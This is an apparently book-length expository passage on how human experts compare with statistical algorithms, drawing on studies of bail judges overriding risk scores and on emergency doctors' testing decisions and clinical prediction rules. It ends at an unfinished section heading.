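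When the endoscopists kept their own answer despite the machine's disagreement, they were right in 79 percent of cases, compared with only 46 percent for the radiologists. But in 223 cases the radiologists' first answer was right and the machine's was wrong. If they had always known which answer to trust, their accuracy would have been about 95 percent.

The endoscopists changed their answers 418 times even though the machine agreed with them, and were right to do so in 245 of those cases. A more general version of the conditions allows for such changes by requiring that the surplus of right over wrong decisions in each kind of disagreement be larger than any net loss from abandoning shared answers. The endoscopists had a net gain of 72 from these changes, which added to their advantage over both the machine and their own first answers.

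Only three of the seven teams beat both the clinicians and the machine. In those three, the clinicians had been more accurate than the machine to begin with, though only barely in one. In the other four, the machine had been more accurate, as is usual in research on experts and formulas.

In the four failures, clinicians overrode the machine too often. They kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements, and more than half of those decisions were wrong. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, who instead call the failures a "dominance trap," in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

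## Bail: do judges know something the algorithm does not?

Judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide on bail, and they can overrule it. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She can release him outright, set an amount of money he must put up first, or refuse release. By law, the decision depends on a forecast of whether he would miss a court date or, in most states, commit another crime if released.

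Wrongly jailing or wrongly releasing a defendant can do serious harm. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are held there.

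The usual reason for letting judges overrule a score is that they have private information, meaning facts not used in the score. A judge may read a police officer's account of the arrest or notice that the defendant seems confused. Researchers have enough bail records to test whether this information improves decisions, but the records don't show what defendants whom judges detained would have done if released.

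### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court can find out whether a defendant will come back for trial only by releasing them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues call this the selective labels problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). In machine learning, a label is a known outcome, and here only the defendants whom judges chose to release have one.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 miss court. An algorithm that learns from these outcomes will estimate a 20 percent risk for everyone with this record. If the judge picked the 60 arbitrarily, that estimate is about right, and releasing all 100 would lead to about 20 missed court dates. But she may have jailed the other 40 because of something missing from the records, such as a plan to leave the state. If half of those 40 would have missed court, releasing all 100 would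 lead to 32 missed dates, even though the algorithm's data would be the same in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the older comparisons of experts and formulas largely ignored this problem. A hiring study, for instance, usually has performance ratings only for the applicants who got the job.

The outcome is missing only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed. Outcomes are on record for everyone the judge released, including those the algorithm would jail.

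### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Kleinberg and colleagues used this one-sidedness to make a comparison that needs no guesses about people in jail. In New York City, the judge who hears a case is essentially whoever is working in that courtroom at the time, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Imagine two judges with 100 cases each:

- The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court.
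- The strict judge releases 80 people, and 15 of them miss court.
- The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it ranks as riskiest. If six of those ten missed court, 12 missed dates remain.

The algorithm has now released 80 people, as many as the strict judge did, but with 12 missed court dates instead of 15. Every outcome in this comparison was observed, because the lenient judge released all 90.

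The team had records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and set aside about a quarter of them for a final check. They trained an algorithm on the rest using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs included age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. The target was failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its best-known "crime" results for New York are about missed court dates.

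Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent were arrested again. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it was high and considered jail worse. In the second case, their forecast would match the algorithm's, but their threshold for jailing someone would be higher.

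Comparing strict and lenient judges helps to separate these explanations. If all judges ranked defendants by risk and differed only in their thresholds, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient one jailed, plus the riskiest of those the lenient one released. The team sorted judges into five groups by leniency. Compared with the most lenient group, the second most lenient could have drawn all its extra detainees from the 12 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third came from there.

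The comparison would mislead if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that the records don't show, because the algorithm would then start from a group they had already screened well. To check this, the team trained a model only on people the lenient judges had released and used it to predict outcomes for people the stricter judges had released. The predictions were accurate on average, which they would not have been if the lenient judges had screened much better.

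### A model of the judges' own choices

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm on the same records to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior, much as Goldberg had modeled the ratings of clinical psychologists. When a judge's decision differs from this model's prediction, something outside the records must have influenced her. If that influence was useful private information, the judges should do better than the model.

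The judges did worse. The table compares each stricter group of judges with the most lenient group. The last three columns show how much missed court dates fell under the judges' actual decisions, and how much they would have fallen if the model of the judges or the risk algorithm had chosen the same number of extra defendants to detain.

| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Actual judges (%) | Model of the judges (%) | Risk algorithm (%) |
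|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 26.9 |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6 | 25.4 | 34.9 |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 49.8 |

The model had no information about who missed court. It did better than the judges by applying their usual preferences consistently. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded facts influencing judges, perhaps including a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, were mostly noise.

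Part of the model's advantage could have come from pooling many judges. The team therefore built separate models of seven judges with very large caseloads, and each model also did better than the stricter groups. This test is less direct than Goldberg's, which compared each psychologist with a model of that psychologist. It also leaves open whether a few judges use private information well but don't show up in the average.

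### What the simulated policy would change

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the possible gain for the whole city by simulating a policy in which the algorithm ranks every defendant by risk and the court releases those with the lowest risk. No court has tried this, and the simulation assumes that judges never overrule the ranking. It also assumes that the people whom judges had jailed, whose behavior on release could not be observed, would have behaved like released people with similar records.

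The judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 11.3 percent of all defendants missed court. If the court had released the same number in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, it could have cut the share who missed court by 24.7 percent, to 8.5 percent. Alternatively, it could have jailed 42 percent fewer defendants, lowering the share in jail from 26.4 to about 15.3 percent, with no increase in missed court dates.

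Most of the first gain came from jailing risky people whom the judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are known. The team also tested a worst case in which the most lenient judges used private information perfectly, so that everyone they jailed would have missed court if released. The paper reports that the remaining gains in this case were 14.4 percent fewer missed court dates or 18.5 percent fewer people in jail. However, the rates it reports alongside those percentages imply gains of only about 7.5 and 11 percent. Both sets of figures still show some gain, even though the assumption is far too generous to the judges.

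A national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties gave similar results, but with smaller gains. Misconduct here meant either missing court or being arrested again. The simulated policy reduced misconduct by 18.8 percent at the same jailing rate, or reduced jailing by 24.5 percent with no increase in misconduct. The data did not identify individual judges, so the team could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

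New York judges may also have been trying to prevent violence, regardless of what the law required them to consider. The algorithm would have helped with that too, even though it was trained only to predict missed court dates. The simulated policy reduced arrests for new crimes by 11.1 percent and for violent crimes by 15.0 percent.

Arrests are a poor measure of crime, however, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, warn that criminal justice data carry the biases of the institutions that produced them. The main New York result is less exposed to this problem because courts record who fails to appear. But not everyone who misses a court date has fled. The Harris County defendant who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere would count as a failure to appear.

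The algorithm's effect on race depends on how the court uses its ranking. Black people were 48.8 percent of all defendants and Hispanic people were 33.2 percent. The table shows who would be in jail under four policies, all with the same total number of people detained:

| Policy | Fall in missed court dates (%) | Black share of those jailed (%) | Hispanic share of those jailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
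| Judges' actual decisions | – | 57.3 | 31.6 |
| Algorithm's ranking | 24.7 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Ranking adjusted to match the judges' racial mix | 24.6 | 57.3 | 31.6 |
| Ranking adjusted to match the mix of all defendants | 23.0 | 48.8 | 33.2 |

Without adjustment, the algorithm would jail slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. Eliminating the disparity would shrink the reduction in missed court dates by less than two percentage points. But to do this, the court would have to rank defendants separately within each racial group and detain Black defendants only above a higher level of predicted risk than White defendants. Some people would object to that on principle, and it might not be lawful.

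### When judges overrule the score

The simulations compare an algorithm with judges, but courts usually give the algorithm's advice to a judge, who makes the final decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic city that has used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases from 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

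The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, past convictions and pending charges. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6 and release if it is lower. The judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

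Counting how many overrides proved right would not work, because nobody knows what happened when a judge jailed someone against the tool's advice. Some judges also override the tool only because they are more lenient or more strict than its designers. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases the same share of defendants.

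Misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again, and both rates cover only released defendants. If a judge releases 80 percent of her defendants, those she released are compared with the 80 percent who have the lowest scores. A judge who ranks people exactly as the algorithm does will have a difference of zero, however lenient she is. A positive difference means her ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

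Some of the people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the team had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Cases again went to judges more or less at random among those working the same shifts. For each score cutoff, the team plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against the share of defendants that judge released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. At many cutoffs, some judges already released nearly everyone below the cutoff, so the estimate did not go far beyond the data.

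About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. In the 2023 working paper, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. The team estimates that letting the algorithm decide at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offenses a year, counting missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 percent figure in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* and add that the other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

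The working paper also estimates that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the people they released, but an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants. Taken literally, these figures mean that the people they jailed were safer than those they released, and would have had a misconduct rate of about 9 percent outside jail. This conclusion is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so much of the gap could be chance, although another way of fitting the line gave a lower estimate of 13.5 percent. The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

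The judges might have had aims that a misconduct rate doesn't measure. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could have ignored the law or cared more about some offenses than others. The results were similar when the team counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When the team weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The team also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. If a judge was protecting only one kind of defendant, that judge should have done well with the others, but in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

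However, these judges had little chance to gather private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore mostly measures how well judges use the extra facts in a report. It is weak evidence about fuller hearings such as those in Harris County, where magistrates heard from both sides.

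### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the best judges because the estimate for each was too noisy. Instead, they formed a "high-skill" group of all the judges whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. This loose definition probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the remaining judges was 3.5 points above it.

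The two groups overrode the tool equally often and at the same risk scores. They also gave similar weight to facts the tool already used. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The team modeled each group's decisions from the facts available to the tool, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, while the better judges did better than theirs. In lens model terms, the better judges had a positive *C*.

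The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone's safety, even though these factors predicted misconduct.

They also overreacted to other people's cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out awaiting trial, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts, even though such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The better judges' release rates barely changed.

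In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The judges' decisions fit their answers. Among defendants with the same risk score, the weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision.

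These conditions complicate the claim that the better judges predict more accurately. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, part of those judges' success came from changing what defendants did rather than from picking safer people to release. That is still a contribution, and a tool that only sorts people into "release" and "detain" cannot make it.

A court that wanted to let only skilled judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them in advance. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Judges who had been police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result is barely significant by the usual test, and with so many traits tested it could easily be a coincidence.

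Past performance is more useful. The team split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. A court could learn something about a judge from her record, but it would need a lot of cases, near-random assignment, and a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the meantime, it would have to decide how much freedom to give judges with no record.

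### Why the predicted gains mostly failed to appear

If algorithms rank defendants much better than judges do, giving judges the score ought to help. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested this with a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants on nine factors, mostly from their criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the design. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases:

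| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 948 | 943 |
| Released on a signature, with no cash (%) | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Missed court (%) | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| New criminal activity (%) | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| New violent criminal activity (%) | 6.3 | 5.2 |

The score made almost no difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterward. It may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive. The effect was probably small partly because the judge was already using the facts that the score summarizes. Even without seeing the score, the judge was harsher toward defendants who scored high.

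The trial also raised doubts about the tool's thresholds. Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considerably worse than jailing someone needlessly. A judge who rejects a severe recommendation may simply disagree with the designers about how much worse a new crime is.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude from the wider research that such tools have had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions." They note that most of the tools in use are simple statistical formulas, but the mid-Atlantic study suggests that a better algorithm would help less than having judges follow the existing one. Following that city's point system without departures would have reduced misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and replacing it with a machine-learning algorithm would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4. The New York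 simulation left out the effect of such departures because it assumed that nobody would override the algorithm.

Kentucky is an exception to the pattern of modest effects, at least for decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) studies the state's judges, who already knew whether a 12-question formula classed a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32 percent of those. The formula did not change, but a new law then recommended that judges waive money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

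The recommendation applied to scores up to 13. Someone could reach 13 with a pending case (7 points), an earlier failure to appear (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2). One more point, for having no verified means of support, would make them high risk and remove the recommendation. People on either side of this line are very similar, so Albright compared how the treatment of each group changed when the law took effect.

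Lenient decisions rose by about 40 percent for defendants just below the line. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of this increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. After allowing for that, Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with a misdemeanor charge and no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognized as low risk.

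Albright's explanation is that the law changed who would take the blame. McKay points out that people can see a bail judge's mistake when she releases a man who then commits a crime, but not when she jails a man who would have behaved. This is the selective-labels problem again, and here it affects the judge's career as well as the data. When the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame for a bad outcome. The judges may also have felt obliged to follow the legislature, and the study cannot fully separate that motive from fear of blame.

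The Kentucky result also weakens an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues. They cite a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges received bail guidelines that drew on statistical predictions. Those eight judges' decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges had been misjudging risk, since judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. But judges might also follow a guideline because it protects them from criticism, even if they learn nothing from it about the defendant.

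So a court can change decisions a great deal without improving forecasts. Albright's estimates measure only how often judges were lenient, not whether they released the right people. The gains in the New York simulation came from choosing better whom to release.

Sentencing is harder still, because judges may legitimately consider much more than the risk of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly for this reason. They warn that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, that might not justify changing her sentences, which also have to reflect deterrence, retribution and remorse.

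Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* among the evidence that officials may respond to a tool differently depending on a person's age or social position. At sentencing, youth tends to raise a risk score because young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may also consider a young defendant less to blame. A judge who gives him a shorter sentence than his score suggests may have understood the forecast and decided that something else mattered more.

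## Medicine: testing, diagnosis and triage

Doctors' mistakes are easier to trace than those of bail judges, who cannot find out how the defendants they jailed would have behaved. A patient sent home with an undetected heart attack often gets worse, and hospital or death records will show it. Researchers can therefore study both unnecessary tests and missed illnesses, but their findings on how doctors compare with statistical rules differ. Using a large statistical model, researchers found serious mistakes in whom doctors test for heart attacks. But in reviews of the short scoring rules used at the bedside, doctors usually do about as well without them.

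### An early rule for chest pain

Many people come to emergency departments with chest pain, and most of them are not having a heart attack. In the 1980s the American physician Lee Goldman tried to sort them with a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain* (Goldman et al., 1988) reports that he and his colleagues built the sequence from the records of 1,379 patients and tested it on 4,770 others at six hospitals.

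The protocol identified 88.0 percent of the heart attacks and the doctors identified 87.8 percent, counting each admission to the coronary care unit as a diagnosis of heart attack. Among patients who were not having a heart attack, the protocol correctly ruled one out in 74 percent and the doctors in 71 percent. Following the protocol would have cut unnecessary admissions to coronary care by 11.5 percent.

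The rule did modestly better than the doctors, much as rules did in Meehl's reviews. The comparison was slightly unfair to the doctors, who may have admitted some patients because of other heart problems.

### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used a much larger model to look for mistakes in doctors' decisions about testing. They had records of 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They defined a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart, which no test in the emergency department can confirm. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an x-ray. The cardiologist can open the artery during the same procedure with a metal tube called a stent. Catheterization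 costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. A stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, is cheaper and safer, but a patient who fails it still needs catheterization.

Doctors ordered one of these tests in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of the patients they tested then had a stent or bypass surgery. The team trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including past diagnoses, earlier laboratory results and the main symptom. The team used the model to find groups of patients whom doctors might have handled badly, and checked what had happened to them.

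Over-testing was the easier mistake to establish, because every tested patient has a result. Only 1 percent of tested patients in the lowest-risk tenth needed treatment, compared with 55 percent in the highest-risk tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which many health economists would consider reasonable, but the cost ranged from $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth to $1,352,466 in the lowest. A hospital willing to pay up to $150,000 per year of life gained could have dropped 62 percent of the tests.

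Over-testing alone would not show that doctors misjudge risk, since they may order extra tests because they are paid for them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer separate the two explanations with a model of the decision. In a simplified version with a perfectly accurate test, testing is worthwhile if

*b* > *c* / (*t* − *s*),

where *b* is the patient's risk of a blockage, *c* is the cost of the test, *t* is the value of treating a blockage and *s* is the cost of treatment. A doctor who believes the risk is *h* and gains *v* from each test will instead order one if

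*h* > (*c* − *v*) / (*t* − *s*).

Suppose a test costs $10,000 and treating a blockage has a net benefit of $500,000. Testing is then worthwhile for patients whose risk of a blockage is above 2 percent. A doctor who gains $4,000 per test will test anyone above 1.2 percent, so she will needlessly test patients between 1.2 and 2 percent. But if she estimates risk correctly, she will still test everyone above 2 percent. Payment can therefore explain over-testing, but if doctors also fail to test high-risk patients, they must be misjudging the risks.

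### The patients whom doctors did not test

Even in the highest-risk group, doctors tested only 38.3 percent of patients. They may have overlooked the danger, or they may have seen something reassuring that was not in the model's data. Nobody knows what the missing tests would have found, which is the selective labels problem again.

The model's predictions were clearly too high for these patients. If they had been right, testing all the untested high-risk patients in the evaluation sample would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found. The model had no access to the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors can read during the visit. When the team added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of patients, and for every highest-risk patient whom doctors had not tested.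 Doctors evidently had useful information that the original model lacked, and a hospital that let that model order tests by itself would have ordered far too many.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer followed the untested patients for 30 days to see whether doctors had also made mistakes with them. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or blockages that doctors discovered late. Common clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of these events exceeds 2 percent. The rate was 1.1 percent among all untested patients who were suitable for treatment, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But it was 8.3 percent in the two highest-risk groups, which made up just under 1 percent of untested patients.

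Doctors might have recognized the danger but thought these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. If so, they should at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful even for someone who cannot have a stent. Yet among high-risk patients who had neither a heart attack test nor an ECG, 4.3 percent suffered one of these events within a month. That is lower than the 7.5 percent for all untested patients in the same risk group, which suggests that some doctors had good reasons not to test, but it is still more than twice the guideline threshold. In these cases, the doctors do not seem to have suspected a heart problem.

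The strongest test came from differences between shifts. A patient's time of arrival determines which team treats them, and some teams test more often than others. For example, a triage nurse may tell the doctor that a patient is sweating, or may put it down to the weather. The researchers measured how often each shift tested its other patients, and compared people who arrived at the same hour and on the same day of the week but were seen by different teams. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were very similar in age, sex, income and predicted risk.

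On average, arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on patients' health. But among the fifth of patients the model rated as highest-risk, the death rate over the next year was about 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of roughly a third. More testing therefore helped these patients, although the effect did not show up in the average because most patients had little to gain.

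The size of the effect calls for some caution. On the quarter of shifts with the least testing, 5.8 percent of the highest-risk patients got a test, compared with 32.3 percent on the quarter with the most. A 2.6-point fall in deaths would therefore mean roughly one life saved for every ten extra tests, which is a lot given that the researchers assume in their own cost calculations that a stent prevents only a quarter of the harm from a blockage. Teams that test more might also be more alert in other ways, although better care in general should have helped lower-risk patients too, and they did no better on those shifts.

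Doctors failed to test some patients who should have been tested, and estimates of how many range from 15.6 to 99.5 percent of the number they did test. The lower figure counts only the group with a clear reduction in deaths, while the higher one assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. The ECG results make the higher figure hard to believe. A national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits also showed both too much and too little testing, with 52.6 percent of tests going to patients who were unlikely to benefit. Those records had no information about shifts, so the team could not repeat its best analysis.

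Telling doctors to test less would not solve the problem, because changing their threshold for testing does not correct how they rank patients by risk. On low-testing shifts, the share of the lowest-risk patients who were tested fell from 3.0 to 0.4 percent, but the share of the highest-risk patients also fell, from 32.3 to 5.8 percent. Doctors misrank patients partly because they give obvious symptoms too much weight. A patient with chest pain was 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than a patient with the same predicted risk who had come in for another reason.

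### Where doctors keep up with the rules

Most rules in everyday medical use are far simpler than this model. A clinical prediction rule typically adds up points for a few symptoms and facts about the patient, and the total determines whether the doctor should order a scan or an x-ray. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, gives points for signs such as a fast heartbeat and for recent surgery.

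*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reviewed 31 studies that tested these rules against doctors' judgment on the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and sore throats, and provided 46 comparisons. The review included a rule only if it had been tested on patients other than those used to develop it. This requirement excludes much of the inflated accuracy that favored statistical models in older research on violence.

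Sanders and colleagues looked at how many patients each method cleared, meaning classified as free of the disease, and how many of the cleared patients actually had it:

| Missed cases among cleared patients | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer, but raised more false alarms | 2 |
| About the same, and the rule raised fewer false alarms | 9 |
| About the same, and false alarms were similar | 17 |
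| About the same, and the rule raised more false alarms | 10 |
| Rule missed more | 8 |

No rule beat doctors on both missed cases and false alarms. Nine rules would still have been worth using, because they matched doctors on missed cases and raised fewer false alarms. But doctors had the same kind of advantage in ten other comparisons, so the overall result is close to a draw, slightly favoring the doctors.

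A similar pattern appears in prognosis, or predicting how a patient will fare. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* reports a median AUC of .73 for statistical models and .71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the model, 35 favored the clinicians, and 58 showed no significant difference. The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration, meaning how well stated risks match actual outcomes. A doctor who gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk of death when only ten of them die is poorly calibrated, even if she ranks patients correctly by risk. Anyone who acts when a risk passes a set threshold needs good calibration as well as a good ranking.

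Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reviewed research on decision aids in emergency medicine and summarized their findings in the title, *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment, and Are Seldom Superior*. A rule can therefore enter practice with good evidence that it is accurate but no evidence that it is more accurate than the doctor who will use it.

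### Missed cases and false alarms

Two methods can look very different even if they are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with symptoms of a dangerous disease, and 100 of them have it. A doctor and a rule sort them into the same four groups:

| Risk group | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 400 | 2 |
| Low | 300 | 8 |
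| Medium | 200 | 30 |
| High | 100 | 60 |

The rule sends everyone above the very low group for a scan, missing 2 cases and raising 502 false alarms. The doctor scans only the medium and high groups, missing 10 cases but raising 210 false alarms. Which of them looks better depends on whether a study reports missed cases or false alarms. Their AUCs would be identical because they rank the patients the same way.

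The rule and the doctor differ only on whether to scan the low-risk group. Scanning those 300 people finds 8 more cases and adds 292 unnecessary scans, or 36.5 for each case found. The rule's threshold is better if missing a case is more than 36.5 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Otherwise, the doctor's is better.

Sanders and colleagues think differences in thresholds explain most of the disagreements they found. Some of their studies fit this explanation well and others do not:

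| Condition and number of patients | Method | Sick patients found (%) | Healthy patients cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clot, 8,138 | Doctors | 71 | 69 |
| | PERC rule | 96 | 25 |
| Lung clot, 607 | Doctors | 54 | 76 |
| | Wells score, lower cutoff | 79 | 57 |
| | Wells score, higher cutoff | 59 | 78 |
| Lung clot, 1,038 | Doctors | 90 | 58 |
| | Revised Geneva score | 89 | 33 |
| Leg clot, 405 | Doctors | 76 | 89 |
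| | Wells score for leg clots | 62 | 72 |
| Sore throat, 310 | Doctors | 53 | 68 |
| | Centor model with a treatment rule | 100 | 66 |

The PERC rule clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Compared with the doctors, it would have caught about 140 more clots by sending about 3,500 more people for tests, or 25 for each extra clot. In the study of 607 patients, the Wells score looks much more cautious than the doctors at its lower cutoff, but the two are almost equally cautious at the higher cutoff.

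Differences in threshold cannot explain the results of the other three studies. The revised Geneva score found no more clots than the doctors, yet it cleared far fewer healthy people. For leg clots, the doctors were better on both measures. The sore throat rule found many more infections than the doctors with almost the same number of false alarms, but only 15 patients in that study had an infection.

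### Bedside information, feedback and the quality of the rule

Doctors may beat a short rule because they can see things it leaves out, such as how ill a patient looks. The ECG results show that such information can matter a great deal. It may also explain why doctors do better against rules than bail judges do, since the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a written report and a five-minute video hearing.

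Some medical rules use the doctor's judgment as an input. The Wells score for lung clots adds points if the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. In the study of 607 patients, the doctors' judgment was their answer to this same question. A near tie between the doctors and the score is therefore weak evidence about how doctors compare with a formula that doesn't use their judgment.

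The rules may also have helped the doctors. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, and the form could include the items in the rule. Such forms may make doctors more accurate by ensuring they look for the important signs. In ordinary practice, without the form, some of these doctors would probably have done worse.

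Quick feedback may also explain doctors' success, since Kahneman and Klein argued that intuition needs it. An emergency doctor who orders a scan may have the result within hours. But if she sends a patient home, she may never hear about the clot that another hospital finds a week later. She therefore gets much better feedback on false alarms than on missed cases. Quick feedback also doesn't explain why doctors match the models at prognosis, where the outcome may take months to appear.

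There is some evidence that doctors learn with practice. For each additional year since their training, doctors in the heart attack study tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients 0.04 points less often. Grove and Meehl had found that experience made little difference. The heart attack study's result is a correlation, which could also arise if weaker doctors left emergency medicine sooner.

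The quality of the rule also matters. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built models with different numbers of variables. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted patients' risk used 224. Doctors gave most of the 49 roughly the right weight but neglected many others that were individually minor. A bedside score with a handful of items leaves out even more variables, so it has little chance of finding what doctors miss.

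Crude sums did well in Dawes's work partly because small samples cannot support complicated formulas. Hospitals now have enough records to estimate many small effects, but a model built from those records may still be less accurate in a hospital with different patients or equipment.

The two teams also studied different questions. Sanders and colleagues compared each rule with the doctors' judgment across all the patients in a study. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for groups of patients for whom doctors were making mistakes, and their evidence does not show that the model would do better than the doctors if it replaced them. Doctors can match a rule overall and still make consistent mistakes that a good model could help identify.

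Finally, many of the studies behind the apparent tie between rules and judgment were small or flawed. One study of ankle injuries that found the two about the same had only 18 patients, so it may have been too small to detect a difference. In the 2015 review, 87 percent of studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. One common flaw favored the rules. Researchers often calculated the score afterward, when they may have already known the diagnosis.

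### Whether rules improve care

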